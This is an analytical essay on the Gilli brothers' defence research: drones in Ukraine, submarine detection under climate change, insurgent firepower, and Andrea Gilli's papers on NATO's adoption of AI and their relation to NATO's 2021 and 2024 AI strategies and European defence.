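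Other writers still see a contest between measure and countermeasure. In December 2025, an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued that Ukraine's growing drone production had not given it a decisive strategic advantage. Russia had acquired its own drone arsenal but still relied on costly infantry assaults and missile strikes. The writer concluded that drones were "evolving the hider-finder competition", the brothers' own term, and were not revolutionising war. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they cannot take or hold territory or protect the people living there.

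CNAS (2024) found that electronic warfare was the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine. Both armies also used software to track down drone operators, hung wire nets, and tried to ram or shoot down drones with other drones. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that a jammed drone may lose its target or fly home early. Designers are responding with drones that need less guidance from a pilot.

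The war in Ukraine partly supports the argument of Gilli and his co-authors, judged by their own tests. Infantry still fight at close range, and small drones have helped defenders at least as much as attackers. But they expected defenders to benefit because air defences would stop drones, whereas in Ukraine the drones often stop the attack. The evidence now counts against them on whether drones help the weak. They had written that if drones were a weapon of the weak, the weaker side should rely on them more, especially against a much stronger enemy, and Ukraine has done so.

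Russia quickly adopted the same methods, which has limited Ukraine's gain. The theory in the brothers' 2016 article can explain why small drones spread so fast between the two armies, since these drones are easy to build and need far less support than a TB2. The article's conclusion that worries about the spread of drone warfare were exaggerated is much harder to defend.

Counting losses can also mislead, because a drone that Ukraine shoots down may still have served its purpose. Russia launches one-way attack drones alongside its more expensive missiles, and according to CNAS the drones use up Ukraine's interceptors and reveal where its air defences are. The radar study did not consider drones used as decoys, and it left the combination of new drones and new tactics to later research.

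### Submarines in a warming ocean

The brothers had borrowed the idea of hiders and finders from naval warfare, and they returned to that subject in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), written with the scientists Ricchi, Russo and Carniel and published in the *Texas National Security Review*. Some analysts believed that better sensors and machine learning would soon make the ocean "transparent" and leave submarines unable to hide. When Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, one scholar warned of "the coming end of the submarine".

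This would matter most for nuclear weapons. Britain and France rely on missile submarines because an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them in a first strike. The five authors objected that the forecasters had assumed sensors would improve but had not considered how the ocean might change.

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. Radar waves penetrate at most about 100 metres of water, while sound can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres, and sometimes thousands. Its path depends on the water's temperature and salinity, which climate change alters. The authors simulated transmission loss, which is how much a sound weakens between two points, using ocean conditions for 1970–1999 and projected conditions for 2070–2099. The greater the loss, the closer a listener has to be to detect the submarine.

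| Area | Expected change by 2070–2099 |
|---|---|
| North Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | Detection significantly harder |
| North Atlantic, Greenland Sea | Detection moderately harder |
| North Atlantic, near Tenerife | Modest changes |
| Western Pacific, Sea of Japan | Moderate increase in transmission loss |
| Western Pacific, Philippine Sea | Moderate increase in transmission loss |
| Western Pacific, South China Sea | No significant increase |

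Warming would thus help submarines hide in most of the areas Gilli and his co-authors studied, and most of all in waters that matter to NATO. They suggested that Russia or China might send more submarines into the North Atlantic, partly to draw Western forces away from the Pacific. The same conditions would help British and French missile submarines stay hidden.

The simulation changes only the climate and holds everything else equal, including the sensors. The authors faulted forecasts of a transparent ocean for doing the reverse, assuming better sensors in an unchanged sea. They acknowledged that the outcome would depend on whether technology or climate had the larger effect, and that navies might adopt ways of detecting submarines that do not use sound. The simulated future begins in 2070, so the results are weak evidence about the 2040s, when Australia's new submarines are due to enter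 the water. The results do show that analysts can't assume the sea will stay the same, and they weaken the case for cancelling submarine programmes now.

### Rifles and guerrillas

In their work on drones and on China, the brothers mostly concluded that technology would not rescue weak states and armed groups. In *Weapons of the Weak*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Pischedda, Gilli and Gilli (2025) found a technology that did help. They asked why governments defeat some insurgencies and lose to others. Scholars had usually looked at the character and strategy of the two sides, or compared the insurgents' firepower with the army's.

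The authors thought this comparison left out how guerrillas fight. Insurgents avoid battles in which the army could use its heavier weapons. They ambush a patrol and leave, so their effectiveness depends on how many soldiers they can kill or wound in that short time. An army that buys more tanks improves its relative firepower without making the patrol much safer.

Pischedda and colleagues measured guerrilla firepower in absolute terms, as the ability to inflict casualties with small arms in hit-and-run attacks. They traced its growth to mid-nineteenth-century inventions that made guerrillas' ordinary weapons steadily more lethal over the next 150 years. Using new data on counterinsurgency campaigns from 1800 to 2005, they found statistical support for the claim that greater firepower improved insurgents' chances of success.

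Rifles improved over the same two centuries that brought nationalism, mass politics and the end of the European empires, which also made rebels harder to defeat, so the effect of the weapons is difficult to isolate. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, and it fits the 2016 theory. A rifle needs no data link, airfield or team of analysts, so a poor, loosely organised group can use nearly all of its power. A small attack drone is closer to a rifle in this respect than to a TB2, but the data end in 2005, before insurgents had such drones.

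## Papers on artificial intelligence for NATO, and later work on European defence

Gilli approached artificial intelligence (AI) much as he had approached drones, by asking what else an armed force needs before the technology is useful. In February 2019, a few months after joining the NATO Defense College, he wrote a short policy brief, *Preparing for “NATO-mation”* (Gilli, 2019). In it he responded to fears that AI would suddenly shift wealth between countries, upset the military balance or turn diplomatic crises into wars. He used the word "NATO-mation" for a process by which the alliance would prepare for AI and adopt it.

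Gilli considered the technology important. Processors were getting faster, people were producing far more digital data, and software was improving at machine learning, which means finding patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer has written. He imagined online shops predicting customers' needs accurately enough to send goods before anyone ordered them. He expected such software to spread across borders and industries, including defence, as accuracy improved and costs fell.

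### Why Gilli expected slow change

Gilli argued that a technology can shift economic power quickly only if it rapidly changes how countries create wealth and some countries cannot adopt it in time. Steam engines took about a century to have their full effect. Computers arrived in the early 1950s but did not noticeably raise measured productivity until the mid-1990s. Such inventions need other inventions, new infrastructure and changes in people's habits before they have their full effect.

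Electricity and the fuel engine took effect faster. But Gilli reasoned that a technology with large and immediate effects must also be quickly available, so few countries will fall behind. A government that invests heavily in it may even subsidise its rivals.

This reasoning leaves out technologies that are easy to use but hard to make. A country can adopt AI quickly by paying foreign companies for access, but the profits and control stay with the few countries that have the chips, data centres and engineers. Those countries would gain power even if everyone else used the technology just as much.

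Gilli thought the pessimists about AI and military power contradicted themselves. If AI is easy to turn into weapons, rivals will soon copy or counter it, and nobody will keep an advantage for long. He did not think it would be easy, because commercial technology is not designed for combat and simple countermeasures can defeat it. A small mistake in handling data could send a vessel below its maximum depth, and an enemy could feed false data into a system. Software was already the main cause of delays and cost overruns in buying weapons, and he expected these problems to multiply.

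Gilli's historical example was the French navy, which tried in the mid-nineteenth century to offset Britain's superiority at sea with new technology. Steam engines freed its ships from the wind but limited their endurance. Iron hulls could not stay afloat when hit, and explosive shells had a shorter range than solid shot. He wrote that these technologies took almost a century to transform naval warfare.

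That estimate is generous. France launched the armoured steamship *Gloire* in 1859, Britain launched *Warrior* a year later, and wooden battleships were soon obsolete. The episode supports Gilli's point that rivals catch up, but it is poor evidence that they have plenty of time. His argument also accounts better for weak countries catching up than for a strong one pulling ahead. He and his brother had just argued that the complexity of combat aircraft protects the leading country. If AI is equally hard to master, that difficulty could protect whichever country leads, which may not be a NATO member.

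### Escalation and complements

Gilli answered the fear that AI could cause escalation partly by pointing out that automation is old. Torpedoes corrected their own depth and course in the late nineteenth century, and warships soon had mechanical devices for aiming their guns. The comparison is weak, because these machines only helped to hit a target that an officer had already chosen, whereas the fear about AI is that software will misjudge what an adversary is doing.

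His other answer relied on the economic idea of complements, goods that people use together, such as cars and fuel. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Gilli's example was again drones, which made live video cheaper and so increased demand for bandwidth and analysts. A shortage of either limits what the drones can do. In his 2025 slides on future warfare, Gilli noted that a single Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, used five times the satellite communications of the 1991 Gulf War. He expected AI to create similar shortages, which he thought would be worse the more disruptive AI turned out to be.

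Gilli accepted that algorithms might misread signals and draw countries into a spiral of confrontation. But he thought this worry rested on the assumption that countries would have battle-proven autonomous systems that could defeat most countermeasures and had all the complements they needed. He considered those conditions extremely hard to meet, and wrote that without them AI "can deliver very little in battle".

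This is the weakest step in the brief. Unreliable systems are more likely to misread an adversary, so the difficulty of building good systems is not reassuring if governments use bad ones. Gilli expected competent armed forces to deploy intelligent machines only as they solved the problems, but a government that is losing a war or is afraid of falling behind may not wait. Escalation also does not require an autonomous weapon, because a commander can start a battle on the advice of software that only analyses data.

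Gilli advised NATO not to fear an AI arms race. He suggested that Vladimir Putin, who had spoken of AI as the key to controlling the world, might have wanted to frighten NATO into slowing down, since Russia lacked the technological base to compete. He argued that if Russia wanted to move money from its nuclear weapons and submarines to unproven technology, the allies should probably encourage it. He wanted NATO to adopt AI to keep its military superiority, start dealing with shortages of infrastructure and talent, and make sure that its own values shaped how armed forces used the technology. He did not discuss how rivals would react, although an alliance that adopts AI to stay superior gives them a reason to speed up, even if its own officials do not feel they are in a race.

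### The 2018 workshop and the 2020 strategy paper

Gilli organised a workshop on AI and warfare in 2018 to collect ideas for a possible NATO strategy. According to Gilli's CV, it brought together roboticists, economists, historians, international lawyers and practitioners, and NATO headquarters began work on an AI strategy a few months later. The timing does not show that the workshop influenced the decision. Headquarters had asked to take part, also according to the CV, so officials there were already interested.

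In December 2019 the NATO Defense College published *The Brain and the Processor*, a volume Gilli edited on how people and machines work together. Antonio Missiroli, who had helped examine Gilli's doctoral thesis and was now NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, wrote the foreword. He was less reassuring than Gilli had been, writing that new technologies already gave states and other groups many ways to harm civilians and infrastructure as well as armies, and could change the balance of power. Gilli had warned in his brief mainly against overestimating the effects of technology, but Missiroli quoted the futurist Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate them in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

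Nadia Marsan and Steven Hill, of NATO's legal office, wrote the volume's chapter on international law. Hill also based his *AI’s Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020) on their work together.

A year later, Gilli and Gilli published a longer research paper, *NATO-Mation* (2020), with Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. It made proposals for the strategy itself and recommended a "3S" approach. General André Lanata of the French Air Force wrote the foreword. He headed Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for developing the alliance's future forces and methods, and he presented its motto, "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up", as a concrete version of the 3S approach.

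Lanata agreed with Gilli that the machines were not the main difficulty. Companies would develop the technology, but NATO had to change its organisation, culture and procedures quickly enough to use it before it became obsolete. He wanted the alliance to start with working commercial products to show results early, then build the computing systems and recruit the people needed to use AI widely. He thought soldiers should have informed trust in the machines rather than blind faith. He also called ethical reflection essential but told political leaders that it "must not slow us down" in research.

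Lanata praised the paper, but he had an interest in promoting its proposals. He wrote that many of them closely matched his command's own efforts, and that the paper "comes in handy to make our case" for continuing those efforts. He was also asking for more money for innovation.

Gilli's report on a working group at a November 2020 conference contains some of the practical proposals. The Istituto Affari Internazionali had organised the conference with Lanata's command and the University of Bologna. In the resulting volume, *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, Gilli summarised a recent NATO Defense College report, probably *NATO-Mation*, which proposed that NATO set up an "AI champion" to help member states understand and adopt the technology. The champion would run small projects to find out what worked and later help with training. Governments could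 also agree on goals and a timetable, as they had in an earlier pledge on cyber defence.

The participants raised difficulties that the 2019 brief had mentioned only in passing. Allies disagreed about privacy and data sharing, and without shared data their systems might not work together. Armed forces would have to attract people with unusual skills, who might not want an ordinary military career. One participant noted that the allies were giving higher political priority to the command that runs current operations than to the one that prepares for the future, which could hold back the use of AI. The group did not expect AI to take decisions for NATO's governing council soon, because machine learning needs a lot of data and political decisions depend on judgement that is hard to turn into data.

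### NATO's strategies of 2021 and 2024

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021. It aimed to encourage responsible use, speed up adoption, protect the allies' technology and guard against malicious use by others. It also set six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

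Three years later the alliance revised the strategy. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the original predated ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that the new version made generative AI a top priority. NATO now considered it vital to use this technology, which produces text, images, sound and computer code, "as soon as possible" where applicable.

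| Subject | Gilli's papers, 2019–2020 | 2021 strategy | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Expect a shortage of talent; help allies with training | Build a workforce of technical and policy specialists | Retrain staff, change job roles and place experts in military operations |
| Data and infrastructure | Prepare for infrastructure to limit the use of AI | Build secure data infrastructure | Treat good data as a precondition; watch energy use and the supply of public data |
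| Getting started | Begin with small projects | Propose specific uses, new structures and new programmes | Widen the range of uses and move them into service faster |
| National commitments | Agree on goals and a timetable | No comparable commitment in the published summary | Take measurable steps through NATO's defence planning |
| Values | Make NATO's values part of how it uses AI | Six principles | Tests, standards and review procedures to apply them |

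The overlap is considerable, but it is weak evidence of influence. In November 2020, a month before the research paper came out, NATO (2020) had already described its work on new technology as adopting it and governing it responsibly. The 2021 strategy also divides military AI into enterprise, mission support and operational uses, the same three categories that a participant had suggested in Gilli's working group. Gilli and the officials were evidently discussing the same ideas, and either side could have influenced the other.

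NATO was more worried than Gilli about how others would use AI. In 2021 it expected AI to make threats faster, and in 2024 it warned that AI-assisted disinformation might affect elections and demoralise societies and armed forces. His brief discussed enemies mostly as a source of countermeasures that would make AI less useful.

### Military AI since the 2019 brief

On 25 March 2025 NATO completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system combines data from many sources and helps commanders find targets and plan operations. In an article for Wavell Room (2025), a British website on military affairs, members of the task force introducing the system called it an "AI-enabled digital warfighting system". They had worked on the problems behind the purchase for about a year, often as volunteers.

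Six years after Gilli compared AI with steam, NATO was bringing AI into its command posts. In April 2025 NATO Allied Command Transformation described a staff assistant called AIDA that was due to draft documents and query data. The command expected that each officer might eventually have a team of AI agents to do research, write briefings and collect comments from colleagues. By then the technology itself seemed to be developing much faster than the comparison with steam had suggested.

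Gilli's argument about complements has held up better. Members of the Maven task force described their work as mainly a matter of people and culture, although they had an obvious interest in stressing their own part. *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the allies' infrastructure was unequal and that NATO had no means of enforcing common standards for AI. NATO (2026) made compatible infrastructure, the use of data and a digitally skilled workforce central aims of its digital strategy that January. Gilli had told the alliance to prepare for shortages of these kinds.

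But Gilli did not consider that AI can also relieve shortages. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with software because human analysts could not keep up. Generative AI can also write some of the code that Gilli expected to cause ever greater delays, though engineers still have to test it and make it work with existing weapons. An armed force with too few analysts or programmers may therefore gain more from AI than his argument implies, although AI is less able to make up for a lack of bandwidth, electricity or reliable data.

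The Maven purchase also bears on his claim that few countries would fall behind, because European forces can use the system but depend on an American supplier for it. One participant in Gilli's working group warned in 2020 that Europe's shortage of high-tech companies might cause tension with the United States and leave gaps in capability. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* describes a related problem inside Europe. NATO wants the allies' systems to work together, while the European Union puts more weight on technological sovereignty, the ability to do without foreign suppliers. If the two do not coordinate, their systems may be incompatible in a crisis.

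The evidence on escalation is mixed. In a 2026 study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, concluded that using AI in an attack does not in itself make nuclear war more or less likely, because governments will react to the damage, whatever kind of system caused it. This fits Gilli's calmer view. But the study also found that the speed and opacity of AI systems, and the physical infrastructure they depend on, leave more room for human error, misperception and miscalculation. These risks can arise without the battle-proven autonomous weapons that Gilli thought the danger depended on.

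His 2025 slides list "algorithmic-based precision" among the features of the war in Ukraine, along with drones, long-range artillery and commercial satellite communications. Judging by the lists of his work at St Andrews and the Istituto Affari Internazionali, he has published nothing since 2023 specifically on generative AI, autonomous weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

### European defence

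Gilli's recent writing is mostly about how Europe should defend itself, a subject that had already come up in the working group. Some participants thought that a serious discussion of military AI would be hard until Europe had a more integrated defence market and industry. Gilli's thesis had explained that governments resist this integration because they use arms programmes to protect jobs and exports at home. He also reported that Samsung and Nokia had grown into technology giants in medium-sized countries. This was a reason not to expect too much from integration, since a large single market was not always the deciding factor.

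Andrea Gilli wrote the policy brief *Before Vegetius: Critical Questions for European Security* (2024) with Mauro Gilli and Niccolò Petrelli. Vegetius was the late Roman writer behind the maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war, and the title implies that Europeans have questions to settle before they start preparing.

In January 2025 the journal *Comparative Strategy* published an article by the brothers and Gorana Grgić, which the University of St Andrews lists as "NATO, multi-domain operations and the future of the Atlantic alliance". Multi-domain operations combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, and they depend heavily on shared data and communications, which AI also needs.

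"Rearming Europe" appeared in April 2025 in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence. Gilli also wrote "Europe needs also minds, not just guns" with Missiroli and others for ISPI, a foreign-policy institute in Milan. The claim in that title is close to his 2019 warning to NATO that a shortage of talent could hold the alliance back even if it had the technology.
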